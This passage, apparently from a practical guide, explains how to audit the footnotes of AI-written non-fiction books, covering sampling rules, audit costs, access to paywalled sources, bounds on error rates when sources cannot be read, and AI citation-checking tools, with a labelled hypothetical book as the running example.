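| 8% | 73% | 188 |
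| 10% | 55% | 291 |
| 20% | 7% | 559 |
| 30% | Under 1% | 597 |

A pass only settles whether to go on checking, and the true error rate may well be above 5%. A book in which 10% of notes have major failures passes slightly more than half the time. For stronger assurance, a checker can use the limits in GAO's manual, which give 90% confidence that no more than 5% of items fail. They allow no failures in a sample of 45, one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 or four in 158. These sample sizes are for sets of more than 5,000 items, so slightly smaller samples could be enough for a book with 600 notes.

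The checker has to choose one of these pairs in advance. Suppose the checker plans to check 45 notes, finds one failure, and then extends the sample to 78 in the hope of finding no more. If 5% of the notes are bad, this raises the book's chance of passing from about 10% to 14%. Extending the sample again to 105 notes, with two failures allowed, raises it to 17%. GAO therefore tells auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and judge it by the same table. The Harlewick rule also has a second sample, but its limits already allow for that. The checker should write down the limits, the definition of a failure and the sorted list of notes before opening the first source.

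A checker who reaches the failure limit before finishing the sample may still have reason to continue. Stopping at the seventh failure is enough for a decision but gives a poor estimate of the error rate, because the stopping point depended on the failures. GAO suggests considering whether to test the rest of the sample, since an estimate of the error rate helps show how serious the problem is.

Failures can also show which other notes need checking. If three of the four failures cite Vossler's book, the checker should look at every note that cites Vossler. IAASA recommends this when errors share a feature, and the current British edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), has the same passage. The additional notes do not count towards the random sample. An author may argue that a failure was a one-off and should not count either. The auditing standards accept this only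 in extremely rare cases, after extra work has established with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't represent the rest.

After the author has corrected the book, the checker should draw a new random sample, because the author knows which notes were in the old one. Corrections can also introduce errors. The US government removed the seven nonexistent sources from its health report, but NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version.

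Sampling saves a lot of work when most books are good. With a 5% rate of major failures, the Harlewick rule requires on average about a tenth of the work of a full audit. For a book by an AI research agent, where perhaps 20% to 60% of citations do not support the text, the sample will nearly always lead to a full audit. An editor who knows that such an agent wrote the notes and that nobody has checked them could skip the sample and start the full audit.

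## What does checking every source cost?

The cost of a full source audit depends on the number of footnotes, the time each one takes, the checker's hourly rate and the price of reading the sources. Under plausible assumptions, checking the 600 Harlewick notes would take 350 hours of human work and cost about $27,000. That is more than a professional fact-check of a whole book usually costs, and the author normally has to pay for it.

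### The formula

hours = (cited works × minutes per existence check + claim-source pairs × minutes per support check) ÷ 60

cost = hours × hourly rate + price of access to the cited works

A checker has to look up and pay for a work only once, however many notes cite it. But they have to check separately whether the work supports each claim it is cited for, because each note relies on its own passage.

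This estimate for the Harlewick book assumes that every note cites a different work, that an existence check takes 5 minutes, and that a support check takes 30, including the time to get the source and fill in the record sheet. The existence checks then take 50 hours and the support checks 300. The total of 350 hours is nearly nine weeks of full-time work, which costs $17,500 at $50 an hour. If each of the 240 paid sources costs $40, access adds $9,600, bringing the cost of the whole audit to $27,100.

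The length of the support check has the largest effect on the total:

| Minutes per support check | Hours | Labour at $50 an hour | Total with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | $7,500 | $17,100 |
| 20 | 250 | $12,500 | $22,100 |
| 30 | 350 | $17,500 | $27,100 |
| 60 | 650 | $32,500 | $42,100 |

Most books cite some works repeatedly, which makes an audit less expensive. If the 600 notes cited only 200 works, 80 of which charged for access, the audit would take about 317 hours and access would cost $3,200. The total would be about $19,000.

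Other work can add more hours. Having a second person repeat the support check on 60 of the notes adds 30 hours. Somebody also has to repair the bad notes that the audit finds. If a deep research agent wrote the book and 120 to 360 notes fail, repairs at half an hour each would add another 60 to 180 hours.

### How long checking takes in practice

The assumption of 5 minutes per existence check fits the pace of the NOTUS reporters who spent five days on the 522 citations in the Make America Healthy Again report. At eight hours a day, that is 4.6 minutes per citation if one reporter worked full time, or about nine minutes if two did. They were mainly checking whether sources existed, so their pace is weak evidence of how long a support check takes.

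Better evidence on support checks comes from Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports running 3,078 articles from its programmes through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half the staff spent a month reviewing those. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 54 minutes per article for each person. If five people did nothing else, each article took four and a half hours of staff time. The post does not give the size of the staff or the number of citations, so the time per note is unknown.

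The reviewers had expected invented sources, which they could have found quickly, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed because they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. The staff could find such failures only by reading the sources. These articles came from new editors using the chatbots of 2022 to 2025, so a book by a current research agent may have fewer of these failures. The checker would still have to read just as much to find out.

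Wiki Education concludes that its staff would spend far more time verifying AI-written articles than researching and writing them from scratch. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for a short text. Someone writing from sources reads each one once and notes the page, while someone checking an AI-written text has to look for a passage that may not exist, and may then have to do the research anyway.

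American law reviews come close to a full source audit on every article they publish. Student editors collect the cited works and compare each footnote with its source. The students usually work without pay, so very little of the cost appears in the journal's budget.

EFA's *About these rates* (2026) lists a median rate of $50 to $60 an hour for fact-checking, based on a survey of more than 1,100 members of the Editorial Freelancers Association in the United States. Cross (2025), who sold a mountain bike to pay for a check of her first book, also gives $50 an hour as a common starting rate in *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here’s how to work with one*.

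Checking a whole book typically costs $7,000 to $10,000, or more for a long one, according to beSpacific's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren’t Remotely Ready for AI*. Factual, an American agency, lists prices in *HIRE A FACT CHECKER* that start at $12,000 for 70,000 to 80,000 words, and it charges double for rush jobs. The agency keeps part of the fee. Its founder says in Nieman Storyboard's *A new freelance business works like a “dating app for fact-checking”* that the checkers receive a fixed fee per project and aim to earn at least $30 an hour.

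Quotes for checking the same book can differ more than tenfold. In Esquire's *Why Nonfiction Book Fact Checking Should Be an Industry Standard*, a writer describes receiving about 30 offers, from $1,500 to $20,000, to check her 110,000-word book about a murder case. She paid $4,000 for a check that took about six weeks, or about $17 an hour if the checker worked full time. The offers probably differed in how much checking they included as well as in the hourly rate, so it helps to ask whether the checker will open every source.

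The table converts these fees into time, assuming a rate of $50 an hour and a book with 600 notes like the Harlewick history.

| Basis | Hours | Minutes per note |
|---|---|---|
| EFA's pace of 25 pages an hour, for 80,000 words | 13 | 1.3 |
| $4,000, the fee in Esquire | 80 | 8 |
| $7,000 to $10,000, the range from beSpacific | 140 to 200 | 14 to 20 |
| $12,000, Factual's starting price | 240 | 24 |
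| $17,500, the labour for the Harlewick audit | 350 | 35 |

Nobody can open 600 sources at 1.3 minutes each, so the pace in the first row must describe a much lighter check. EFA's chart also lists fact-checking at $60 to $72.50 per page. At 25 pages an hour, that would be at least $1,500 an hour, so the page figures are doubtful. The other fees buy 8 to 24 minutes per note, and the checker must use some of that time to check statements without a footnote and call people the author interviewed. These prices also normally assume that the author supplies the sources. Factual, for example, requires an annotated draft showing where each fact came from. An author who cannot say where an AI system got its facts would have to pay for that search as well.

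The most reliable estimate for a particular book comes from its own spot-check, because the record sheet includes the minutes spent on each note. Rasheed and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI research reports, which they call audit effort:

audit effort = total minutes an expert needs for a sample of claims ÷ number of claims in the sample

If 60 randomly chosen Harlewick notes took 22 minutes each on average, all 600 would take about 220 hours. If the times had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the margin of error would be about 50 hours. The estimate could still be too low if a few notes cite distant archives, since a sample of 60 might include none of them. The checker should estimate the time for those notes separately.

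### What publishers check, and who pays

Schmidt states in *Can We Trust Book Publishing to Tell the Truth?*, an industry newsletter, that publishers have no fact-checking departments. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), they leave accuracy mostly to the author. In the contract quoted in Esquire, the author guarantees that all statements in the book are true or based on reasonable research. Many readers nevertheless assume that the publisher has checked the facts in a non-fiction book.

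Publishers do pay for other kinds of review. A copy-editor may notice a misspelt name or two dates that contradict each other, and a lawyer may read the manuscript for libel, but neither opens the sources of 600 footnotes. Hachette told Esquire that relevant facts may come up during legal vetting, but that a book's author is responsible for its accuracy. Even thorough editing is no substitute for checking the sources. In Rosenbaum's case, 26 faulty quotations survived five rounds of editing.

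Publishers have long argued that checking every book would cost too much. Liability may be another reason not to check, even for publishers that could afford it. *Cảnh báo đỏ với các nhà xuất bản sách phi hư cấu*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Znews, quotes a senior editor at a large publisher who raised the subject of checking after finding many errors in manuscripts. The editor was told that if the company hired fact-checkers, it would become responsible for the checking.

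An older History News Network article reports that a few editors at major publishers had begun to include professional fact-checking in their services, though the industry had not agreed on who should pay. When the publisher doesn't cover fact-checking, the money comes out of the author's advance. The author in Esquire received a first instalment of $50,000 and had about $29,000 left after her agent's commission and taxes. A full audit at the Harlewick price would have used nearly all of that remainder before she paid for research, travel or rent.

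### Getting hold of the sources

The Harlewick example assumes that none of the 240 paid sources is available free anywhere. With a real book, the checker can often read a paywalled source legally for less than the listed price, or for free. The table lists the main ways to do this, roughly from the cheapest and quickest to the most expensive and slowest. Prices vary by country and library.

| Route | Usual cost to the checker | Usual wait |
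|---|---|---|
| Open copy on a publisher's site, in a university repository or in a digital library | Free | None |
| Full-text search in scanned books | Free | None |
| Public library card with access to databases | Free for local residents | None, once the card is valid |
| Reading in a university library as a visitor | Free or a day fee, plus travel | A day |
| Request to the author | Free | Days, and some authors never reply |
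| Interlibrary loan | Free or a small fee | Days to weeks |
| Purchase of a single article | Often $30 to $50 | None |
| Purchase of a book | A few dollars second-hand, over $100 for some new academic works | None for an e-book, otherwise days |
| Visit to an archive, or an order for scans | Travel or copying fees | Weeks or longer |

Free legal copies are much more common for recent journal articles than for scholarly books still in copyright, so a history that relies on academic books from the 1980s will usually cost more to check than a medical book that cites recent papers. Books published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States, and digital libraries offer many of them in full. If a book cites 600 different sources at $40 each, every additional 10% that are free to read saves $2,400.

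An open copy may differ from the version the note cites. Authors often deposit the accepted manuscript, which has the same argument as the published article but different page numbers. The checker can test the statement against the manuscript, but needs the published version to confirm the page and the exact wording of a quotation.

Full-text search helps the checker decide what to order. HathiTrust, a digital library run by research institutions, lets anyone search many books that are still in copyright. It lists the pages where a word appears but doesn't show the text. If "salt tax" appears on page 121 of Vossler's book and not on page 212, the checker knows to request a scan of page 121. Google Books often shows a few lines around the search term. With either tool, the checker still needs to read the passage itself.

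Loans and requests to authors take time, but almost all of it is spent waiting. A checker who sends all the requests in the first week can read the free sources in the meantime. In a nine-week audit, most loans would arrive before the checker needed them.

Trying every cheap way to get a source can cost more than it saves. At $50 an hour, a $40 article costs as much as 48 minutes of work, so a paid checker should buy it rather than spend an hour looking for a free copy. A reader who checks a book in their spare time may prefer to search.

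Suppose that libraries and authors can supply 150 of the 240 sources free, that interlibrary loan supplies 50 at $10 each, and that the checker buys the other 40 at $40 each. The fees come to $2,100 instead of $9,600. If each of the 200 free or borrowed sources takes an extra 10 minutes to request, that adds 33 hours of work, or about $1,700, which still leaves a saving of nearly $6,000.

### Making a book cheaper to check

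An author can save the checker many hours by keeping the evidence while writing the book. Cross stores a digital copy of every source, including scans of book pages, in one folder and links to each file in a footnote in her draft. She also highlights the passage she used so a fact-checker doesn't have to read the whole document. If she calculated a figure herself, she includes the calculation in the footnote.

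An author can likewise require an AI system to give, in every note, the page number, a link to the stored source and the passage that supports the statement. Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents record an identifier or web address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval for each source. They argue that checking a report should take far less effort than producing it, and that a system fails this test if reviewers have to reconstruct its reasoning from activity logs.

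If stored passages cut the average support check from 30 minutes to 10, the Harlewick audit would take 150 hours instead of 350, saving $10,000 in labour. That reduction is an assumption, and it depends on where the passage comes from. A program should copy the passage from the source file, because a language model asked to supply it might invent it. The checker also needs the surrounding page, because an excerpt about a proposal to double the salt tax could end just before the sentence in which the council rejects it.

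The person who submits the text can do the first round of checking. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that staff now remove flagged text from live articles and ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. The text can return only if the contributor does this. A publisher could require the same of an author who used AI, and would then need to pay only to have the quoted passages checked. The total work might not fall much, but the author who chose to use AI would do most of it.

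Restricting the AI system to sources that are free to read would eliminate access fees. But the best work on a subject may be in a book that costs money, so a history of Harlewick that cited only free websites would probably be worse.

This drawback is smaller when a free collection covers the whole subject. Bruenig's *Technical Details of My LLM-Generated Book* describes a reference work on American labour law that he produced mainly with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. He had already built a plain-text database of every National Labor Relations Board decision since 1935, plus related Supreme Court cases. A program found the 100 most-cited cases and, for each, the 100 most recent cases citing it. Gemini summarised each of the 10,000 citing cases in about 100 words, and Claude turned each set of 100 summaries into one section of the book.

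A checker with access to this database would not need to buy any sources, and a program could confirm in seconds that every cited case exists. Legal citations also make passages easy to find. A search for "90 NLRB 289" finds where a decision mentions that case, which helps because the decisions are long. The 100 cases in one of Bruenig's files came to more than 3.3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), or roughly 25,000 words per case.

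The support check would be harder. Claude worked from Gemini's summaries rather than the decisions, so either model could have introduced an error. A general statement about how the Board applies a rule may rest on dozens of cases, and the checker would have to decide how many to read. The summaries alone add up to about a million words. If Bruenig kept them, a checker could compare the book with the summaries and a sample of the summaries with the decisions. Bruenig edited the text himself but doesn't report how often the summaries were right, so although his method shows how to make sources easy to reach, we don't know how accurate the result is.

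### When a book grows faster than anyone can check it

An AI system can add pages to a book with almost no human time, but each new page adds to the work of checking. Woit describes an extreme case in *The First AI QFT Textbook*. The physicist Xi Yin had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write a textbook on quantum field theory under his supervision and made the work in progress public. The version Woit downloaded had 3,527 pages, and by the next morning the book was 57 pages longer.

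At half an hour per page, which is optimistic for advanced physics, checking the first version would take about 1,760 hours, or 44 weeks of full-time work. The 57 new pages would take another 28 hours, so three people working eight-hour days could not keep up with the growth. A commenter on Woit's post estimated from the project's public record that the system was making about 1,000 changes a week, many of them more than 300 lines long. A page might therefore change within days of being checked.

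Few people could do this work, whatever the pay. Gregory Moore, a physicist whose own research the book covers, looked at small portions on subjects he knows well. He found missing definitions, a derivation with no reference, and an equation that was seriously wrong if he had read it correctly. A general fact-checker at $50 an hour would be unlikely to notice these problems. Moore wrote that they made him wonder how far he could trust the parts on subjects he knew less well. Because he chose passages that concerned his own work, his findings do not give an error rate for the whole book.

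An author has to stop changing the book before an audit begins, because a verdict applies only to the version the checker read. If the text changes later, a program can compare the two versions and list the altered passages, so the checker has to recheck only those.

The author can also set a budget for checking before deciding how long the book should be. At $50 an hour, $10,000 pays for 200 hours, which is enough to check about 340 notes at 35 minutes each if all the sources are free. To have every note checked on that budget, the author would have to plan for a little over half as many notes as the Harlewick book has, or store the passages from the start so that each check takes less time.

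## What can be concluded when a source cannot be read?

If the checker can't read a source, they don't know whether the footnote is right. Calculating the error rate from the remaining footnotes, as many people would, works only if the unchecked ones are wrong about as often, which is doubtful in an AI-written book.

Suppose the checker draws 60 of the Harlewick notes at random, can read the sources of 36, and finds that 3 fail. The failure rate among those 36 is 8.3%, but the checker can't tell how many of the other 24 would fail. As before, the Harlewick numbers are illustrative.

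### Why unread notes may be worse

Free sources tend to be websites, official reports and recent articles, while the sources a checker can't open are more often scholarly monographs, archive documents and specialist articles. Authors tend to cite the inaccessible sources for details that few other texts mention. Models are worst at recalling such details.

The AI system may not have read these sources either. Singapore Management University Libraries warns that OpenAI's Deep Research cannot open the full text of paywalled papers. Wheeler (2025), in *Deep research and open access*, sorted the 77 citations in a report that Google's Gemini wrote on officer mental health. Ten were to journal articles for which he believes Gemini had only the abstract. This was a quick count of a single report. A reader without library access would probably have trouble checking those ten articles too.

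The notes to paid sources may also be the best in the book, if the author bought the monographs and gave the files to the AI system. Existing tests don't settle whether notes to paid sources are better or worse than notes to open ones. Onweller and colleagues counted a paywalled page as a broken link, and nearly all the links from the large companies' models worked, so the support scores for those models mostly describe pages that anyone can open.

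### The range that unread notes leave open

Survey researchers face the same problem when people don't answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, calculate the lowest and highest results that the missing answers could produce. For the 60 Harlewick notes, the lowest failure rate assumes that all 24 unread notes are sound, and the highest that all 24 are bad:

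lowest = 3 ÷ 60 = 5%

highest = (3 + 24) ÷ 60 = 45%

The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of notes whose sources the checker could not read. Anyone who reports 8.3% for the whole sample is assuming that 2 of those 24 notes are bad, and the 36 notes with readable sources can't confirm that.

An example from Horowitz and Manski shows how such an assumption can mislead. An American survey sampled 6,812 young people, and 5,556 of them answered a question about employment in 1991. Of those who answered, 78% had a job, so the true figure for the sample was between 64% and 82%. The weights supplied with the data, which researchers often use to correct for missing answers, gave 80%. That would mean 87% of the people who had not answered were employed. But a separate study had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to have had a job beforehand than those who stayed.

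The range of 5% to 45% covers only the 60 sampled notes. For the whole Harlewick book, sampling error widens it to between 1.7% and 57.5%. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty due to unread sources. If the checker read all 360 free sources and 30 notes failed, the book could still have from 30 to 270 bad notes, again 5% to 45%.

The checker can also try out different failure rates for the unread notes:

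| Share of the 24 unread notes that fail | Failure rate in the sample |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 8.3%, as among the readable notes | 8.3% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 61%, as for the worst large-company model in the PwC test | 29% |
| 100% | 45% |

Someone who assumes that the unread notes are no better than the readable ones, and no worse than that model's citations, can narrow the range to between 8.3% and 29%. Another reader may reject either assumption. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, notes that government agencies usually publish a single figure that relies on an assumption about the missing answers. A checker who gives the full range first lets readers decide which assumptions to accept.

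### Buying a random few

The checker can narrow the range without any assumptions by buying some of the missing sources. Suppose they buy 8 of the 24, chosen at random, and find that 2 of the notes fail. That 25% failure rate suggests that about 6 of the 24 would fail. Adding the 3 failures among the readable notes gives about 9 in 60, or 15%.

| Sources bought | Notes that fail | Estimate for the sample | Range for the sample |
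|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | None | 5% to 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 15% | 8% to 28% |
| 16 | 4 | 15% | 12% to 22% |
| 24 | 6 | 15% | 15% |

The ranges for 8 and 16 sources are 95% confidence intervals. Buying even eight sources halves the width of the range, for $320 at the prices assumed earlier. The estimate for the whole book is less certain, at roughly 6% to 33%, because the 60 notes are only a sample.

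Survey organisations have used this method for decades. They pick some of the people who did not respond and put all their remaining effort into reaching them. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, traces the method to a 1946 paper by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two US states that got about 53,000 replies but had response rates of only 27% and 39%. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 people who had not replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%.

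The checker has to choose at random which eight sources to buy. The eight cheapest would probably be recent articles and second-hand paperbacks, and checking those would reveal little about notes that cite an archive document or an expensive monograph. If one of the eight cannot be obtained, the checker should calculate the result twice, once counting its note as sound and once counting it as bad.

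If a free copy of one of the other 16 sources turns up later, the checker should correct any error in the note that cites it but leave the result out of the estimate, because the eight purchased sources already represent it. According to *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, many survey managers hate to discard late answers, and the economic surveys it describes include them despite the resulting bias.

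### What partial evidence can establish

A checker who can't get the source can often find information about it. Suppose a Harlewick note cites page 58 of Marta Quill's *Northern Customs Accounts* (Hallam Press, 1994), another invented work, to support the statement that herring exports fell by a third between 1688 and 1693. The table lists what the checker might find.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
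|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | The book exists, with this author, press and year | Whether it deals with herring exports at all |
| Abstract or publisher's summary | The subject and the main argument | Most details, and the page |
| Search snippet | Certain words appear on page 58 | What the surrounding sentences add |
| Book review | The book exists, and what a reader took its argument to be | Most individual facts |
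| Another scholar's citation of page 58 for the same fall | Someone else has given the page for this fact | Whether that person read it correctly, or read it at all |
| Reply from Quill | Whether she wrote the book and recognises the statement | Whether she remembers the figures correctly, unless she sends the page |

Another scholar's citation is stronger evidence if it dates from before 2022, because it can't have been copied from a chatbot that made it up. It may still be wrong, as about one in six citations in medical texts were.

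Partial evidence can sometimes show that a note is bad. If a reviewer in 1995 complained that Quill's figures stop in 1685, page 58 is very unlikely to document a fall between 1688 and 1693. To confirm a note, however, the checker should enter "supported" only if the evidence includes the whole statement in the source's own words, as when an abstract gives the exact finding the book cites. Otherwise the checker should leave the verdict as "could not be read" and record the partial evidence under remarks.

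An abstract is often enough to check a claim. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares a scientific claim with the abstract of the cited paper and looks for the full text only if the abstract is not enough. The program decided 67% of cases from the abstract. But the claims in the test were already paired with an abstract as evidence, and many historical monographs have no abstract.

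The same study shows how an abstract can mislead. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the abstract, it marked as supported 34% of the claims that the abstract could not settle. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, marking 33% of the supported claims as undecided. GPT-5.4's mistake is less harmful because the checker then looks for the full text, whereas Claude's leaves a doubtful footnote counted as a good one.

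Partial evidence also narrows the range of possible failure rates. If it shows that 5 of the 24 unread notes are supported and 1 is contradicted, the sample has 4 known failures and 18 notes still open, so the failure rate is between 6.7% and 36.7%. The checker should look for partial evidence before buying any sources, then decide which to buy for the remaining 18 notes.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers on legal briefs that included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of those it did not flag by searching elsewhere. In Canada, a free public database has nearly every judgment since 2001, so a failed search there is much stronger evidence that a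 case does not exist.

For modern research articles, a failed search is also fairly strong evidence that a reference is fabricated. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026), a reprinted press release, describes a second audit by Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia, this time of science and engineering papers. The team's program flagged references whose titles it could not find online, and experts who reviewed 400 of these confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

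### Asking the cited author

A living author can confirm whether they wrote a work, often with a single email. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote on 31 March to six scholars whom an article in the journal had falsely cited, to apologise and tell them that the journal was retracting the article. One of the six, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, said she suspected that most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

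The editor was informing these scholars of a problem that the journal had learned about from a cited scholar. Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch (2026) explain in *Editors' Introduction* that this scholar wrote two weeks after publication to say that the article cited them for something they had not written. The editors confirmed this, checked all 117 footnotes and found five more apparent inventions. The article's author then admitted using AI to generate a list of references. A checker can send a cited scholar the same kind of message, phrased as a question, before deciding on a verdict.

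A denial from the supposed author is strong evidence that a source does not exist, especially if it covers more than the title. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that an editorial attributed a 2025 article in the *Journal of Higher Education* to the sociologist John Skrentny. He replied that he had not written it and had never published in or submitted to that journal, so a garbled title could not explain the citation. The publisher later retracted the editorial because the editors could not explain how the references had got there, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

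Authors are less reliable about what their work contains. Quill may not remember a percentage she published in 1994, or may have changed her mind since. She may object to a fair summary because she dislikes the book's conclusion. The checker should therefore send her the exact sentence and ask for a scan of page 58 in order to judge the passage independently. The message should give the full reference, because a colleague with the same name could have written the work.

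If an author doesn't reply, the note remains unread. Authors who feel misrepresented are probably more likely to answer, so an error rate based only on the replies would be too high.

### What a non-specialist can judge

A checker can sometimes open a source but lacks the knowledge to interpret it. For example, an economic historian may report that a fall in exports was "not statistically significant". This means that chance could explain the fall, but a layperson may think it means that exports did not fall, or that the fall was unimportant.

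A source in another language raises similar problems. Suppose the book gives herring exports of 480 barrels, and a German customs record lists "40 Last". A translation program may turn this into "40 loads". The *Last* was a unit for bulk goods, and its size varied with the port and the cargo, so only someone who knows the local measure can say whether the two figures agree.

Other passages have more than one accepted reading. If the minutes record that the council "let the matter rest", one historian may read this as a rejection of the tax and another as a postponement. A layperson can confirm that the cited historian calls it a rejection, but not that other historians agree. Similarly, anyone can check whether a legal judgment contains a certain sentence, but Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener does not show whether the precedent is still good law.

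The table suggests which verdicts a careful non-specialist can give.

| Verdict | Safe for a non-specialist | Needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The passage makes the statement in nearly the same words | The statement follows only from a formula, a statistical table or a technical term |
| Minor error | A name, date, page or quoted word differs | It is unclear whether the difference changes the meaning |
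| Unsupported | The cited work has nothing on the subject | The passage is on the subject, but the checker can't find the statement in it |
| Contradicted | The passage plainly denies the statement | The author and the source may use a term in different senses |
| No such work | A complete catalogue has no entry, or the cited journal pages contain another article | The source is in an archive, or in a script the checker can't search |

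"Unsupported" is probably the riskiest verdict for a layperson to give, because a specialist may recognise the statement in wording that the layperson doesn't. Laypeople can also wrongly accept a page as support because it is full of the right terms. One of the false citations that Liu and colleagues created for their test turned a statement about "these rules" into one about "any private policies" under Kansas law. A reader without legal training might accept that as a paraphrase.

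A note that the checker can read but not judge should be counted with the unread notes. Suppose the checker passed 33 of the 36 readable Harlewick notes, but passed 5 of them only because the page looked right. The count is then 28 passes, 3 failures and 29 open notes, so the failure rate is between 5% and 53%. As with the paid sources, if there are too many open notes to pay for, a specialist can judge a few chosen at random.

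### Did anyone check such notes before AI?

One objection is that this holds AI-written books to a new standard. Readers accepted hundreds of a historian's footnotes to works they could not see, and few ever ordered a monograph to check one. Human authors also made mistakes in their footnotes.

The usual reply is that readers could trust those notes because of the scholar's reputation and peer review. Peer review is the weaker reason, because reviewers seldom open the sources and may miss notes that the author adds later. Brune and colleagues found that all the false citations in their retracted article had entered the text after the first round of review.

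Reputation gives authors a reason to be careful, but fabricated references often go unpunished. Business News This Week reports that when the Columbia team audited science and engineering papers, journals had retracted only 2 of the 619 with apparently fabricated references. Lawyers risk fines as well as their reputations, yet Liu and colleagues counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, some by lawyers and others by people representing themselves.

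A historian with a university library could usually read the monographs that her readers could not. She wrote the notes to free and paid sources in much the same way, so a reader who found the notes to free sources accurate had some reason to trust the rest. That trust could be misplaced, since scholars sometimes copy citations from other books. An AI system may have been unable to read the same paywalled sources as the reader, and in that case the accuracy of its notes to free sources is a poor guide to the accuracy of the others.

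An AI-written book can therefore earn the same trust as a historian's if a person has read the paywalled sources. If the author says that someone has read them and can produce the page when a checker asks for it, readers have at least as much reason to believe the notes they haven't checked as most historians have given them.

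## Can an AI system carry out the full audit?

An AI system can go through every page of a long book for far less than the $27,000 the Harlewick audit would cost. But it flags some good notes, misses some bad ones and cannot open many of the sources, so people have to check some of its verdicts to tell how good the audit is. The Harlewick numbers below are again illustrative.

### The audit of *Modern Times*

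In 2010, the economist Bryan Caplan asked his readers for factual errors in *Modern Times*, a history of the twentieth century that the British journalist Paul Johnson wrote long before language models existed. Caplan recalls in *assessing modern times* that he got almost nothing back apart from a list of mistakes about Japanese history. In August 2026 he asked ChatGPT the same question, and it found about a dozen errors.

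Ariel Krakowski, a software engineer at Google, then gave the job to Claude Cowork, a tool in which Anthropic's model can plan its own steps, search the web and run code. He uploaded a PDF of the 784-page book and asked Claude Opus 5 to evaluate each significant claim and collect the errors. Claude checked the whole book for doubtful claims, then researched some of them. Krakowski hit the usage limits of his $20 monthly plan a few times and either waited or used extra credits.

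Claude reported 460 factual errors, 117 framing problems and 23 contradictions, or 600 flags in all. Three later checks tested some of them:

| Flags checked | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 84 that Claude had picked as the clearest | Claude | 80 held up |
| A random sample of the rest | Claude | About 15% were false alarms |
| 59 headline errors | ChatGPT | 50 to 52 were correct, 4 or 5 needed qualification, and 4 were wrong or unproven |

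About 5% of the hand-picked flags were false alarms, compared with 15% in the random sample, so the first check alone would have made the list look more reliable than it was. If 15% of the other 516 flags were false, about 439 were right. Adding the 80 confirmed errors from the hand-picked group gives 519, which fits Krakowski's revised estimate of around 500. His account does not give the size of the random sample. If it was 40 flags, 6 of them false, the total could plausibly be between about 450 and 560.

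AI systems carried out all three checks, and the model that had raised the flags did two of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that self-critique and search do not guarantee an independent check of a claim or citation. It mentions the chemistry agent ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed results when it graded its own work. ChatGPT's review of the 59 headline errors is better evidence because ChatGPT comes from a different company, but ChatGPT makes mistakes too. In its earlier list of errors for Caplan, it had accused Johnson of placing freedom of the press in the Fourth Amendment. Claude found that Johnson had written "First Amendment" on page 651, and that the words "Fourth Amendment" appear nowhere in the 1991 edition. ChatGPT had given no page number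 for any of the errors it listed.

Nobody counted the claims that Claude examined, so the 500 errors don't show the share of claims that were wrong either. Krakowski also had Claude check the third volume of H. G. Wells's *A Short History of the World*, and the error rate was more than twice as high. But Wells's text was denser with facts and short enough for Claude to review every flag, so the comparison partly reflects how closely Claude looked.

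Some of Claude's claims go beyond single facts. It reported, for example, that Johnson tends to choose high estimates for the victims of the left and low ones for the victims of the right. Krakowski points out that testing this would require comparing Johnson's figures with all the published estimates and asking whether those estimates are biased themselves.

The main limitation for checking footnotes is that Claude mostly tested whether Johnson's statements were true. It only spot-checked the notes and had no access to most of the cited books, so a true statement with a useless footnote would have passed. There is also little evidence about errors Claude missed, because all three checks covered only passages it had flagged.

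One advantage of checking statements instead of notes is that it covers statements without a source. Language models write all of the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI and the long-term future, mainly through Anthropic's Claude Code, at $3 to $6 for a basic page and $10 to $30 for a better one. The site's creator warns readers that a percentage without a citation may be Claude's guess. A program that tested every citation on the site would skip those numbers.

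### How reference-checking tools work

Many programs now automate the existence check. A typical tool extracts the references from a file, splits each into title, authors, year and publisher, and searches for the title in scholarly databases. If no record is similar enough, it flags the reference.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, measured similarity by counting how many single characters a program has to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other:

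similarity = 1 − number of changes ÷ length of the longer title

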